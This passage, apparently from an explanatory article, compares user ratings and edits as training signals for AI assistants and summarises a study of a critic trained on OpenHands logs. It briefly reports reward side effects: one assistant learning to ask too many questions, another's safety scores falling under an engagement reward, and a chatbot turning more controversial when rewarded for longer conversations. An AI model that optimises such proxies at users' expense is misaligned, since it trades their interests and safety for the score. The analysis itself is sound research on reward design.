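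Refusals and questions are hard to score with either edits and acceptances or chat ratings. An assistant that declines to write a threatening letter produces nothing to accept, and the user may give it a thumbs-down. Asking whether Priya's company gives refunds would have prevented her rewrite, but the benefit of a question appears only in the next draft. Cursor's Composer learned to ask too many questions under one reward, and Meta's chatbot learned to ask too few under a different one. A company could score a question by how little the user edits the draft that follows, with a small penalty for taking the user's time. Refusals have to be judged by someone or something other than the user. Meta used a separate safety reward for this, but safety scores still fell somewhat when it added the reward for hearts.

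### Using ratings and edits together

With both signals, a company can distinguish cases that look the same under either one.

| Priya's rating | What she does with the draft | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Sends it unchanged | The draft worked |
| Good | Rewrites one paragraph | The draft was useful, with a fault in that paragraph |
| Bad | Rewrites most of it | The draft failed |
| Bad | Sends it unchanged | She had no time to fix it, or disliked something else, such as the wait |

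No published study seems to have measured how much information thumbs ratings add to users' edits of the same drafts. Wang and colleagues come closest, using logs from the open-source coding agent OpenHands to train a critic, a model that predicts whether a stretch of the agent's work will succeed. Of the 151,837 stretches, only 4% had a label for code survival (the share of the agent's code that remained in the final merged change), and 6% had a label for whether the pull request was merged.

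A language model marked 24 features in the logs to get more information from the unlabelled work. Thirteen describe faults in the agent's behaviour (such as skipping tests), nine describe the user's next message, and two describe technical failures. When a user's next message asked the agent to remove or undo something, the work was 13 percentage points less likely to count as a success when measured by survival. That gap is surprisingly small, perhaps because many of these requests concerned only part of the code.

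The table compares critics trained on the outcome alone with critics that also learned to predict the features. The first pair of columns gives the chance that the critic scores a real success above a real failure, where guessing would give 0.50. The second pair gives the share of 148 benchmark tasks solved when the critic picks one of eight attempts. Picking an attempt at random solves 57.9%.

| Outcome label | Real work, outcome alone | Real work, with features | Benchmark, outcome alone | Benchmark, with features |
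|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 0.64 | 0.58 | 57.1% | 72.1% |
| Code survival | 0.65 | 0.69 | 63.6% | 73.8% |

The features helped a lot on the benchmark, but on real work they helped only the critic trained on survival. That gain depended on counting work as a success only if all of its code survived. When it was enough for half the code to survive, the critic with features scored 0.54 on real work. The comparison also adds all 24 features at once, so it can't show how much the users' messages contributed.

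Survival labels alone worked better than the critic's predictions when the team chose examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on work whose code had fully survived solved 252 of 500 benchmark tasks, compared with 239 for examples the critic picked, 231 for random examples and 233 without fine-tuning. The differences are small, and chance could explain much of them, but they give no reason to replace a survival label with the critic's prediction where the label exists.

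An older chatbot experiment gives some evidence that adding a second signal can reduce the side effects of the first. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), using signals that favoured longer conversations tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages. Combining length with signs of the user's joy halved the share of controversial messages, from 17% for the baseline to 8.5%. Annotators preferred the combined version to the baseline by 9.5 points, a slightly smaller margin than the 12 points for one of the versions based on length alone.

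Comparing ratings with edits directly would require drafts that have both. If users rated drafts as rarely as Meta's users leave hearts, 10 million drafts would yield about 10,000 ratings. A company could instead ask a random 1% of users for a rating just after they send the email. It would then make about 100,000 requests across the same 10 million drafts, and Priya would judge the draft after she had found the two promises.
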